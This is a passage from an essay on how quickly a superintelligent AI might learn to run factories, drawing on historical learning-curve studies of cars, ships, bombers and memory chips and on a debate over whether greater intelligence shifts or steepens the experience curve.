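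Kokotajlo replied that he gave even odds of flexible continual learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI systems to automate AI research first, after which an advance that seemed likely in 2032 might come within the year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay but thought that models differ from people only in degree. He suggested that people learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could also do. Current systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but he saw both improving.

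*Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, disputes the saxophone comparison. A teacher can restart an AI student from the same state as many times as she likes, and can let it consult an enormous set of notes and write its own tools. Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone essentially perfectly. His reply works best where failed attempts do little damage. In the motor plant, restoring the student to its earlier state would not recover the copper wire it had ruined.

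Patel's argument is mainly about how long it will take to create a superintelligence. A system that learned on the job worse than people do would hardly count as one, so by the time a superintelligence exists, somebody must have largely solved the problem of learning on the job. His argument suggests that learning would be fast after that. Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of an AI work in many different jobs and combine what they learn. One model would in effect be learning every job in the world, and he thinks it might soon amount to a superintelligence even if nobody improved its algorithms. In the December essay he describes a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents would do the jobs and bring their lessons back to a central model, which would absorb them in batches.

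Suppose 1,000 motor plants use the same type of winding machine, and a certain fault appears in each plant about once in ten years. An operator might see it four times in a 40-year career. Copies of an AI in all the plants would together see it about twice a week, and every plant could have the remedy once the central model was next updated with the copies' reports. But sharing reports helps only with faults that occur in more than one plant, and it would not make any fault develop sooner.

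Patel himself expects the benefit of additional copies to shrink. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would probably learn little of importance that the others had not. He suggests the gains may follow a power law in the number of copies, as the experience curve does in the number of units. With an exponent of 1/3, a thousand times as many copies would cut errors to a tenth. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site agreed about consultants, but expected research and even physical jobs to have so many rare problems that the billionth copy would still find something new. If so, pooling what the copies learn would help more in factories than in offices, but complete mastery would also take longer.

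Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and expected AI companies to use 10^27 in a single training run before long, enough for over 3,000 lifetimes. An AI that learned as efficiently as the best people, with no more computation than a brain, would therefore have ample computing power to become vastly superhuman. It would instead be limited by experience, because a computer cannot provide 3,000 careers of winding real coils.

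### Skills that belong to one job or one firm

In his December essay, Patel recounts a dinner at which a biologist said her work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there answered that this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task. He thinks employers value people largely because they pick up such tasks without special training, and that most jobs involve a hundred of them a day.

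David Hugh-Jones goes further in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), a post on his blog Wyclif's Dust. People spend years specialising, and he expects the same of AI, in "a slow grind where different domains of expertise are conquered one by one". He asks whether the tacit skills of a town planner in Leeds would help one in Bristol, or whether a trader could move easily between two hedge funds with different approaches. He thinks this could be true even of an AI smarter than the smartest human, because raw intelligence does not guarantee that it would learn job-specific skills very quickly.

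This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to have something to learn in every new plant, but copies of it could learn in many plants at once. People specialise partly because each has only one body and one career. If 1,000 occupations took six months each, a single learner would need 500 years, while 1,000 copies could finish in six months, provided each had somewhere to practise. If some occupations took longer than others, the total time would depend on the slowest.

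Some learning would still have to happen in sequence. The motor plant cannot learn to stamp good steel sheets until somebody has learned to make good dies for the press. Today, learning is also held to a sequence because a limited number of engineers build the training tasks by hand, although AI systems might take over that work. Financial considerations could also lead companies to tackle industries in sequence. Reed suggests that an AI company's best strategy may be to take over a few well-chosen industries one after another and run them from end to end.

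Hugh-Jones admits that little is known about how much tacit knowledge carries over between contexts. Human experience gives some reason for optimism. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need 100 different professors to learn a new programming language, and an experienced planner from Leeds would presumably become useful in Bristol long before a beginner would. A superintelligence that had learned to run one motor plant should therefore need less time to learn the second. Its experience would help less on the new line of bent copper bars, because it would have fewer similar lines to draw on.

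### Safety limits and slow organisations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their case for slow change on how earlier technologies spread. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, distinguishes the invention of AI methods from innovation, the development of products that use them. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require changes in firms' structure, social norms and laws. In slides with the same title, Narayanan argues that AI now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows the improvement of the products.

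Their example closest to learning in industry is the self-driving car. AlphaZero mastered chess in only four hours. According to Transformer's account of their case study, self-driving cars also improved through repeated trials but took decades, because safety and practical considerations limited how quickly the system could learn from each round. Developers could not let a car that drove badly practise freely on public roads. Safety rules of this kind restrict learning itself, because a system cannot learn from trials it is not allowed to run.

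But Patel's comparison with the teenager suggests that self-driving cars may have taken decades because the software needed so much practice. If it had needed only 20 hours, an instructor with a second brake pedal could have supervised all of it within a month. Caution caused so much delay because the software had to drive so many miles, and it would delay a more efficient learner much less. The history of self-driving cars is therefore good evidence about inefficient learners working under strict safety limits, but it can't show how much of the delay would remain for a superintelligence.

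Factories also differ in how much they can risk. A motor plant with no people inside could let a robot drop rotors for a week and lose only some of them. A chemical plant could not test how close to an explosion it can run, and a plant with a single large press might wait months for a replacement if an experiment broke it.

Showing that a machine is safe may also take longer than making it safe. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a machine causes an injury in fewer than one shift in 10,000. If the regulator relies only on the machine's record, it needs about 30,000 shifts without an injury. Running that many shifts would take 100 identical machines 100 days at three shifts a day. The AI controlling them may master the job on the first day and still have to wait for approval until those shifts are complete.

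Slow organisations mostly delay adoption, though they can also delay learning. Narayanan cites the electrification of factories, where owners who only replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. It took decades for most of them to rearrange their buildings to use small motors at each machine. Some of the delay came from owners not wanting to abandon old buildings, but engineers also had to learn what a good electric factory looked like.

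In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view that many "speed limits" separate a new AI capability from its economic impact, including the need to build products, change how organisations work and deal with regulation. Writing with three colleagues the same month, they also accepted mounting evidence that AI agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. Their argument does not depend on AI staying weak, because capable systems would meet the same obstacles.

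Patel says slow adoption is an excuse for what the models cannot do. Borrowing a comparison from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he argues that skilled immigrants find work in a new economy immediately, and that an AI with human abilities would fit in even more easily. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that had tested one copy would know what to expect from the next. Radiology could support either side. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has also hired 55% more radiologists, Prospect reports. That could mean hospitals change slowly, or that the models still cannot do the whole job.

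A superintelligence with enough money might avoid existing organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers who misuse AI do not have to wait for organisations to adopt it, and the same could be true of a company that builds its own motor plant. Such a company would have no reluctant managers or old buildings to deal with. But it could have more to learn, because it would lack the existing motor maker's experienced operators and past test records and would have to ramp up a new plant.

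### Records that are scattered, unlabelled or missing

A superintelligence that joined the existing motor maker might find less to read than expected. Manufacturers often keep quality reports and work orders on paper, or as scans of handwritten forms that nobody can search. Modern machines generate a lot of data, but each may store it locally, so the team running the winding machine cannot see what happened in the resin oven. Companies that fear industrial espionage may also keep their machines off the internet. Bringing all these records together can take a year or more, and much of the work is persuading departments to share them.

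An AI system could do much of this work quickly and cheaply. It could read a million handwritten forms, convert them to a common format and write the software to search them. But the owner would still have to grant it access to the records, perhaps under pressure from competition, as Davidson expects. Scattered records therefore limit adoption more than they limit learning.

Poor labelling causes a different problem. If two columns in the oven's log contain identical temperatures, they might come from one sensor recorded twice, or from two sensors that happened to agree because one heater was off that month. No one, however intelligent, can tell which from the numbers alone, so somebody has to inspect the oven or ask the technician who wired it. Each question may take only minutes to answer, but a large plant could have thousands of them, and the technician may have retired.

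The most serious gaps are in data that nobody collected. Process engineers usually track a few variables and ignore or delete the rest. If the plant never measured humidity beside the winding machine, even a superintelligent AI couldn't deduce how humid it was on the days when the wire broke. The AI could install a sensor and wait for humid weather, or it could bring in a humidifier and run the test that afternoon. An experiment can often replace a missing record, and it may be more informative because the AI can change one thing at a time.

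The causes of slow failures are much harder to reconstruct. If motors from ten years ago are now burning out and nobody kept their winding settings, the AI cannot trace the failures to their cause. It could examine the burnt windings for clues, but a new experiment would be as hard to speed up as the ageing tests on the resin.

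## How fast factories have learned under human management

To forecast how much faster than people a superintelligence would learn, we need to know how fast people have learned. Economists have measured this in a few industries with unusually good records, mainly cars, ships, aircraft and memory chips. The large improvements took from about two months to about four years. Jovanovic reports that the gains also vary in size, from a few per cent in some individual activities to tenfold in group activities such as assembling airframes.

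Jovanovic adds that much of what looks like learning by doing comes from costly investment. A firm that introduces a new process trains its workforce, assigns extra engineers and gets its equipment running. It does most of this at the start, and productivity benefits long afterwards. If the motor plant hired three extra engineers in its first month and defects fell over the next six months, a graph of defects against motors made would make some of the engineers' contribution look like the result of making more motors.

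### Where a car plant kept its know-how

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) uses detailed data from a large carmaker's assembly plant to trace how people there gained knowledge and where that knowledge ended up. Defects per car fell by more than half in roughly the first two months of production, then much more slowly.

A plant's defect rate depends on hundreds of separate processes, and common faults show up first. At 500 cars a day, a fault that affects one car in ten appears about 50 times on the first day, while a fault that affects one car in 10,000 appears about once every 20 days. Engineers can find and fix the common faults within weeks, but they may need months to notice the rare ones. An AI could diagnose each fault faster than a person, and it might predict some faults from the drawings, but it would have to wait until the plant had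 built enough cars to reveal the others.

The plant started with one shift and later added a second, whose defect rate started close to the level that the first shift had reached by then. If the know-how had been mainly in the first shift's heads and hands, the new workers would have had to go through the same early weeks of high defects. Levitt and colleagues concluded that most of the knowledge did not stay with the workers, even though much of it had passed through them. They note that this is consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, a worker might report that a door seal kept slipping, and an engineer might change the clamp that held it. Anyone who used the new clamp would then fit the seal properly, even if they had never heard of the problem.

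This is encouraging for an AI that takes over an existing plant, because it would receive much of the know-how along with the clamps, machine settings and written instructions. But the ability to copy lessons from one AI system to another would have saved little time here, because people had already found a way to pass them on.

It is less clear how far this applies to other kinds of work. Assembly-line work consists of short, standard steps, and engineers can often build the solution to a problem into a tool. An operator's feel for wire tension is harder to build into a tool, although a humidity sensor and automatic tension control might do much of the same job.

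### Ships and bombers in the Second World War

American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of one standard design, during the Second World War. The first took about eight months from keel laying to delivery, and by late 1943 the average was about six weeks. Because the design changed little, economists came to see the ships as a very good example of learning by doing. In 1965 Rapping attributed the large fall in labour hours per ship to what workers and organisations had learned from production.

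In 2001 Peter Thompson re-examined the case with better data on the yards' capital (their cranes, buildings and equipment). *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) summarises his finding that earlier work had greatly overestimated learning by doing, and that labour productivity rose mostly because the yards had more capital. Thompson also attributed a smaller part of the measured gain to lower quality. Some Liberty ships developed cracks in their hulls, and any hours a yard saved by hurrying its welds would not count as learning.

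A superintelligence would still have needed someone to build the cranes, but it might have decided sooner which ones to order, since some managers presumably found out what they needed only after months of production. Lafond and colleagues also report Searle's 1945 finding that the rate of cost reduction differed more between yards than between types of ship within a yard, which suggests that good management made a real difference.

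Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan had a slower start. Ford began building it in 1941 to make B-24 bombers on a moving line, much as it made cars. The plant delivered few complete bombers in 1942 and didn't reach its goal of about one an hour until 1944. Many recruits had never worked in a factory, there was little housing nearby, and a large share of the recruits soon left. The Army Air Forces also kept changing the bomber's design in response to combat, and each change could force Ford to alter expensive steel dies made for long production runs.

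An AI with suitable robots would have avoided the recruiting and the turnover. It would still have had to alter the dies. It would also have lacked some knowledge that came from outside the plant, since it could not have known in 1942 what weak points bomber crews would find in their aircraft in 1943.

Labour per airframe at Boeing's Seattle plant fell to about a tenth of its initial level in almost three years. Mishina studied the plant and controlled for capital. According to Lafond and colleagues, he found that productivity stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down, and he rejected cumulative production as the source of the gains. In his account, managers learned by solving the new problems that came with expansion. At other wartime plants, managers responded to surging orders by improving production methods, sending work to outside suppliers and reducing absenteeism, mainly when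 the plants were near full capacity.

If pressure caused much of the improvement, some of the three years may have passed before anyone looked hard for a better method. A system that searched for improvements from the first day would not need the pressure. But some responses to pressure involve no learning. When a plant outsources its tail sections, its own hours per aircraft fall even if nobody has found a better way to make a tail.

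### Whether production experience causes costs to fall

Mishina's conclusion about Boeing conflicts with the usual reading of the experience curve, that accumulated production causes costs to fall. Ordinary production data can rarely show which is right, because falling costs can also raise production. If the motor plant finds a cheaper resin and lowers its prices, it will sell more motors, and its cumulative production will rise. Lafond and colleagues cite a simulation by Thompson in which costs depended only on time and random disturbances. As long as buyers responded to lower prices, the usual statistical method still produced a false effect of experience on costs.

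Costs may also fall for reasons that have nothing to do with a plant's own output, such as better machine tools from another industry. Economists try to allow for this by adding a time trend:

log C = constant − α log N − βt

Here t is time in years and β is the rate at which cost would fall even if production stopped. The two effects are hard to separate because output often grows at a steady percentage rate. If it grows at a rate g, cumulative production N soon grows at about the same rate, so log N rises in a nearly straight line over time. Cost then falls at a rate of αg + β a year, and we can estimate only the sum from the data. Suppose cumulative production doubles every two years while cost falls by 19%. The fall could come entirely from experience, at 19% per doubling, entirely from time, at 10% a year, or from any mixture of the two.

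Levitt and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a time trend in some of their analysis of the car plant. With weekly data, the estimated effects of experience and time had opposite signs. This no longer happened with a larger set of daily data.

Production data from the Second World War make it easier to tell whether experience lowers costs, because military needs largely determined how much the United States produced, whatever the price. Output also rose steeply, levelled off and then fell, which makes its effects easier to distinguish from those of time. Ford began making an armoured car, the M-20, in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month by September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to its peak. But the labour hours needed for each car kept falling, and they followed a nearly straight line when plotted against cumulative production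 on logarithmic scales. If the savings had come only from making many cars at once, hours should have risen again when output dropped.

Lafond and colleagues collected 152 monthly records of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, the overall fall in unit cost for more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contract. They also estimated how much of each product the manufacturers had made before the records began, since a firm that had already built 1,000 trucks would otherwise look like a beginner. They concluded that experience and the time trend contributed about equally to falling costs. If a product's cost fell to a quarter, for example, experience would account for one halving and whatever the time trend stands for would account for the other.

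This is the best available evidence that production experience lowers costs, although the effect varied widely between products. The half due to time includes ideas that spread from other industries, which a superintelligence could gather quickly, but it may also include better machines, which somebody has to build. Lafond and colleagues describe work by Bahk and Gort (1993), who found that the effect of calendar time disappeared, or even reversed, once they accounted for the age of each plant's equipment. We therefore can't assume that a superintelligence could skip the half due to time and would have to wait for the half due to experience.

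The half due to experience also has mixed causes. Lafond and colleagues say their data cannot separate shop-floor learning from research and development that grows with production. Sinclair and colleagues (2000) found that a chemical firm's costs followed production experience most closely for products on which it had run research projects to improve the process. Perhaps high output made the research worth paying for, and the research lowered the costs. If so, a superintelligence that could do research cheaply might get some of these savings after far fewer units.

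### Memory chips

Chip plants are a harder case than car assembly because their first output is often mostly scrap. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that manufacturers may have to discard as much as 90% of a new chip's early output, and that this can fall below 10% with experience. Most of the learning therefore consists of raising the yield, the share of chips that are usable. In 1982, yield losses made up roughly 80% of the cost of making 64K DRAM memory chips.

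Irwin and Klenow cite Finan and Amundsen's estimates of yields for an earlier chip, the 16K DRAM. Japanese and American firms both started at about 2% in 1978. By 1982 the Japanese firms had reached 39% and the American firms 26%. If the cost of processing each silicon wafer had stayed the same, the cost of a usable chip would have fallen to about a twentieth of its 1978 level in Japan and a thirteenth in the United States. Finan and Amundsen estimated the yields by fitting a model to market data, not from plant records, and an American industry association disputed that Japanese costs were falling faster.

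Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM. They had no data on what each firm spent, so they estimated costs from market prices and market shares, using a model of how the firms competed. On average, costs fell by 20% each time cumulative production doubled, about the same as for Wright's airframes. Japanese firms learned at the same speed as the others.

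They also found that a chip a firm made itself contributed about three times as much to its learning as a chip made by another firm, whether in the same country or abroad. This gives a rough way to estimate what pooling knowledge could add. Suppose a firm has made 10 million chips and its rivals have made 90 million. If each rival chip counts for about 0.3 of its own, the firm has the equivalent of 37 million chips' worth of experience. If AI systems shared everything they learned in every plant, and all of it were useful everywhere, the figure would be 100 million. That is almost one and a half more doublings, enough to lower costs by about 27%. The saving would be valuable, but far smaller than the gain from raising a 2% yield to 39%.

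Not all of this knowledge would carry over to other plants, since yields often depend on the conditions in one plant. But people can transfer a good deal if they work at it. Engineers at IBM regularly compared the causes of failed memory chips at their plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, Vermont, and yields rose at both. AI systems could make such comparisons continuously. In more recent work on chipmaking, Goldberg and Juhász also find substantial learning across borders. They attribute it to deliberate decisions by firms, which can share their knowledge or restrict access to it. Plant owners could therefore still prevent AI systems from pooling what they learn.

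Experience with one generation of DRAM helped little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found that it lowered later costs in only two of the seven generations, and the effect was weak. Each new chip apparently needed most of its own ramp-up, which is evidence against the idea that one long period of industrial learning would prepare an AI for everything that followed. However, the estimate covers only how earlier output affected later costs, so it does not show that a company with no experience of memory chips could have designed and launched the next one equally well.

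The semiconductor industry also provides good evidence that factories learn very little from output alone. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that the learning curve came from deliberate efforts to raise yields and cut costs rather than simply from producing more. Engineers had to examine the failed chips, choose a change and test it. If they were too busy to study most of the failures, a superintelligence that studied all of them could learn more from the same wafers, but each new test would still take as long as processing a wafer.

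Hatch and Mowery also found that firms lost some knowledge when they transferred a new process from the place where they developed it, because part of what the engineers had learned was specific to that production environment. Better notes would prevent some of this loss, and an AI could keep complete ones. But if a furnace at the second plant heats unevenly in a way the first one did not, even perfect notes on the first furnace will not contain the correction.

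TSMC recently made such a transfer to Arizona. It began building its first plant there in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it had too few skilled workers to install the equipment, but it began volume production in late 2024. TSMC has said that the yield is comparable to that of its plants in Taiwan, where it had already run the process for years, so the know-how evidently transferred well. Because construction, installation and staffing took up most of the three or four years, that period is a poor estimate of how long it takes to learn a chip process, especially one that nobody has run before.

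### Organisational forgetting

The experience curve assumes that a firm keeps everything it has learned, but firms can lose production experience over time, which economists call organisational forgetting. This can happen when skilled people leave, when a firm stops using a method, or when the product changes so much that old lessons no longer apply.

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, tested the idea on the production of a Lockheed airliner. The data were inconsistent with the simple experience curve. A model in which experience fades over time fitted much better. The simplest version of such a model is

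E(this month) = δ × E(last month) + output this month

where E is the experience the firm still has and δ is the share it keeps from one month to the next. If δ is 1, E is the same as cumulative production and the firm forgets nothing.

Suppose the motor plant makes 100 motors a month and loses 4% of its experience each month. Its experience can never exceed 2,500 motors' worth, because at that level it loses as much each month as it gains. If output halves, experience drifts down towards 1,250, and with a learning exponent of 1/3 the labour needed per motor rises by about 26%. On the simple curve, labour per motor would have kept falling. Economists can therefore try to tell the two models apart by studying a firm whose output goes up and down.

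Forgetting probably matters more in some industries than in others. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used original National Archives records from the wartime shipyards and found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier researchers had reported. Records from American tank production also provide little evidence of forgetting. The M-20's hours kept falling after output had dropped, which suggests the same. The airliner may have been unusual, or the shipyards may have depended less on what individual workers remembered.

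An AI would not resign or retire, and its owner could store every version of it, so it should avoid the forgetting that comes from turnover. It would be less protected against changes in the product. Benkard also found that only some of a firm's experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. If a new wing has different fittings, remembering the old ones perfectly helps only where the two are alike.

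### How long learning took and what caused the delays

The table gives the time taken in the main cases, and its last two columns give a judgement about the causes of delay. The periods differ partly because they are measured from different starting points. The car plant's two months start with a finished assembly line, while the periods for Willow Run and Arizona start with construction.

| Case | What changed | Approximate time | Delays that AI might remove | Delays that would probably remain |
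|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car assembly plant | Defects per car fell by more than half | 2 months | Reporting faults and working out their causes | Waiting for rare faults, changing tools |
| Liberty ships | Average building time fell from about 8 months to 6 weeks | 2 years | Training new workers, deciding what equipment to buy | Making and installing cranes and other equipment |
| Willow Run bombers | From the start of construction to about one bomber an hour | 3 years | Recruiting, training and turnover | Building the plant, altering dies after design changes |
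| Boeing bombers | Labour per airframe fell to about a tenth | Almost 3 years | Training, absenteeism, slow search for better methods | Expanding the plant and its supplies |
| 16K memory chips | Yield rose from about 2% to 26% or 39% | 4 years | Analysing failures, poor communication between plants | Processing test wafers, replacing equipment |
| TSMC in Arizona | From the start of construction to volume production | 3 to 4 years | Shortage of experienced installers, if robots could do the work | Building the plant, delivering and fitting machines |

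Training and turnover probably account for much of the delay in the wartime plants, which hired huge numbers of people who had never done the work. Copying a trained AI system to every suitable robot could avoid much of that delay, but would save far less time at a plant like the carmaker's. Better communication between plants would probably help most in chipmaking, where rivals in the 1970s and 1980s learned only about a third as much from each other's chips as from their own.

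None of these studies recorded how many hours people spent thinking, waiting for a machine or waiting for a fault to appear, so they cannot be used to calculate how much faster a superintelligence would have been. People may also have been able to learn faster than they did. Managers at Boeing had to keep delivering bombers while they improved the line, so they could not stop production for a week to try a new method. A company that wanted to learn as fast as possible might set aside part of a plant for experiments and accept the lost output.

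## Whether greater intelligence shifts the learning curve or makes it steeper

Economists have measured learning rates only in organisations run by people, so anyone applying them to a superintelligence has to decide how to adjust them. Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson debated this in 2025 in the comments under Forethought's research note on the industrial explosion, which Davidson wrote with Rose Hadshar. Both expected a superintelligence to learn more than people do from each unit a factory makes. Davidson thought this would produce one large gain, after which costs would fall by the usual percentage per doubling of production. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this would shift the straight line of the experience curve without changing its slope. Kokotajlo thought every doubling might lower costs by more than it does for people, which would make the line steeper.

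### The learning rates they started from

Davidson and Hadshar wanted to know how quickly robots would become cheaper as factories made more of them. If a robot costs half as much, the same resources produce twice as many, and the stock of robots grows twice as fast. They found no trustworthy data on robots, so they collected estimates for other sectors. The learning exponents in the table are the reciprocals of their figures.

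| Sector | Doublings that halve the cost | Learning exponent α | What doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Production |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 0.4 to 1 | Production |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Production |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Production |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Research |
| Whole economy | 3 | 1/3 | Research |
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 | Research |
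| Robots | 1 | 1 | Production |

The first four rows come from *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), which compared the cost and production of 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. The three research rows come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide its raw data.

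The exponent of 5 for chips means that cost falls to a thirty-second with each doubling of all the research ever done on chips, not of the number of chips made. In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that chips improved by 35% a year while the improvement from a given amount of research fell by 7% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives 0.2, the reciprocal of 5. For the whole economy, they divided a 5% fall in research productivity by 1.5% growth, which gives slightly more than 3. Chip costs fall much less with each doubling of production. Irwin and Klenow's memory chips needed about three such doublings to halve in cost within a generation. Forethought treats the two kinds of figure as comparable by assuming that total robot research would double whenever the number of robots did.

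Nagy and colleagues found that production of almost every technology grew by a roughly constant percentage a year, so the production figures make it hard to separate the effect of experience from that of time. The wartime records suggest that experience accounted for only about half of the fall in costs. An exponent of 1/3 is a convenient round number for comparing the two views, but it may therefore overstate how much people learn from making things.

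### A one-time gain

Kokotajlo found the note's forecast similar to his own, though perhaps two to four times slower than *AI 2027*. He doubted the table, however, because he expected a superintelligence to need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice than people, and so fewer doublings in every sector.

Davidson answered that a superintelligence might learn, say, ten times as much from every unit, but that this would not change the exponent. If people would need 100 billion robots to reach a doubling time of one month, a superintelligence would need 10 billion. With α = 1/3, ten times as much experience lowers cost by a factor of 10^(1/3), about 2.15, so a motor that took eight hours of labour would take about 3.7. That saving is useful, but people could also get it by making ten times as many motors.

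Davidson added that if production doubled when the superintelligence took over, effective experience would rise 20-fold. This is right only if the superintelligence also learns ten times as much from the units that people have already made, perhaps by studying old test records more carefully. If only new units count tenfold, a plant that has made 1,000 motors and then makes 1,000 more has the equivalent of 11,000, an 11-fold rise. Labour per motor would then fall to 45% of its old level instead of 37%. The difference soon shrinks as the old motors become a small part of the total. By the time the plant has made 100,000 motors, it has the equivalent of 991,000 if only new units count tenfold, and one million if all units do.

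### Ten-year-olds, plateaus and a rope bridge

Kokotajlo tested the idea that intelligence only shifts the learning curve by applying it to less intelligent people. He imagined mediocre ten-year-olds running a robot company because their rich parents forced them to and paid for it. Under this idea, the children would suffer only a one-time penalty. Once they were making a million robots a year, their robots would be as good and as cheap as Tesla's were at 100,000 a year. He found this hard to believe.

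Davidson agreed that the children would do worse than that. He suggested that they might never make a working robot, or might stop learning from experience while their robots were still hugely expensive, and so reach a plateau where further production no longer lowers cost. He wondered whether human engineers might also reach a plateau, and whether a superintelligence could continue past it.

This was a real concession by Davidson, since a shift alone cannot describe the children's learning. It also shows why past data are a poor guide, because the children's early records might look like a normal experience curve without showing where it would flatten. None of the 62 technologies has a record longer than 39 years, which is too short to rule out a limit that human engineers have yet to reach.

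Davidson's main objection to a steeper curve was that it has "wild consequences". If a superintelligence at first learned ten times as much per unit as people, a steeper slope would later raise that ratio to more than 1,000, and he saw no reason for it to grow. The arithmetic confirms that a steeper slope would make the ratio grow. Suppose people have an exponent of 1/3, a superintelligence has 2/3, and both have the same cost at N = 1. The superintelligence's advantage in learning per unit then always equals N. After production has grown tenfold, it has reached a cost that people would reach only after a hundredfold increase, so it has learned ten times as much per unit. After a thousandfold increase, people would need a millionfold increase to match it, so its advantage is 1,000.

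Kokotajlo replied that extreme ratios are common. They occur whenever one group has reached a plateau and another has not, and when engineers get something right the first time that others could have achieved only by trial and error. Modern engineers can measure a chasm, calculate the forces and build a rope bridge that holds 100 men on the first attempt. An ancient people might have needed a thousand attempts, with most of the bridges breaking or using too much rope. Food scientists who detect a poison in a new product can add a cooking step to remove it, whereas traditional cultures took thousands of years to stumble on such steps. He also noted that the effort needed to get a given amount of firewood probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, while production grew enormously, until people mechanised logging.

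The bridge is good evidence that knowledge can replace a thousand trials. It is weaker evidence for a steeper curve, because it gives one ratio for one task and does not show that the ratio would rise as people built more bridges. The engineers' advantage also came partly from other people's trials, including centuries of failed structures and laboratory tests of rope. A superintelligence would inherit those results, but human engineers already have them. To gain a similar advantage over those engineers, it would have to draw conclusions they have missed from the same evidence.

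Davidson accepted that the ratio could become extreme if people reached a plateau and a superintelligence did not. But he pointed out that the superintelligence could then still be on the old curve, with the same slope, while people no longer followed it. He guessed that experience curves flatten near the limits of the current technology, and that research then moves an industry onto a new curve. With research included, he expected a plateau only near the ultimate limits of technology, or of what people are clever enough to design.

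He also saw one way Kokotajlo might be right. If costs fall more slowly because people find increasingly complicated technology harder to think about, a superintelligence might suffer less from this and have a steeper curve. But he thought the usual explanation was that more complex technology takes more work to improve, which would slow down any mind. He liked the bridge example because it suggested that a superintelligence might invent new ways of organising research that were as great an improvement as the scientific method. Its advantage over people could then be 10,000 to one. It might gain this advantage all at once or gradually, and a gradual gain would look like a steeper curve.

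Suppose a superintelligence finds a better way to learn each time production grows tenfold, and each discovery multiplies what it learns per unit by ten. After production has grown a thousandfold, it has made three such discoveries and learns 1,000 times as much per unit, the same advantage it would get from doubling the learning curve's exponent. A series of one-time gains is therefore indistinguishable from a steeper curve if the gains keep coming at that pace. Launch costs show how closely a series of leaps can follow a single learning curve. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that the cost of sending a kilogram into space fell by 0.34% for every 1% increase in the cumulative payload launched. This is very close to α = 1/3, even though the data include new generations of rocket and changes in the market as well as better production of existing models.

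Kokotajlo said he was fairly confident that steeper curves and several one-time gains together would make the industrial explosion significantly faster than the note implied. He asked Davidson how fast he thought it would be, since the time axis of the note's main graph has no dates. Neither proposed a value for the steeper exponent.

### How much the difference matters for timing

A simple calculation shows what the dispute means for growth. Let N be the number of robots relative to the number at the start, and assume that robots make more robots and never wear out. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the cost of a robot, so it rises as N^α, and

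dN/dt = g0 × N^(1+α)

where g0 is the initial growth rate. With N = 1 at the start, the solution is

N = (1 − α × g0 × t)^(−1/α)

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(α × g0). If the robots would initially double in a year at a constant growth rate, g0 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 a year. With α = 1/3, the formula diverges after about 4.3 years.

Davidson's tenfold shift multiplies g0 by 2.15 and brings the divergence forward to 2.0 years. If only new robots count tenfold, the divergence comes after 2.3 years. Kokotajlo did not say how much steeper he thought the curve would be, but doubling the exponent to 2/3 puts the divergence at 2.2 years.

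| Assumption | Years to 2 times as many robots | Years to 10 times | Years to 1,000 times | Years until the formula diverges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human learning, α = 1/3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Tenfold learning from all robots | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Tenfold learning from new robots only | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Doubled exponent, α = 2/3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The results are similar because most of the time passes during the first few doublings. A shift shortens these early doublings, while a steeper curve has little effect until production has grown. The steeper curve gives lower costs than the full shift once there are ten times as many robots, but by then most of the time has passed. Whether the curve shifts or steepens therefore matters less for the timing of an industrial explosion than it might seem.

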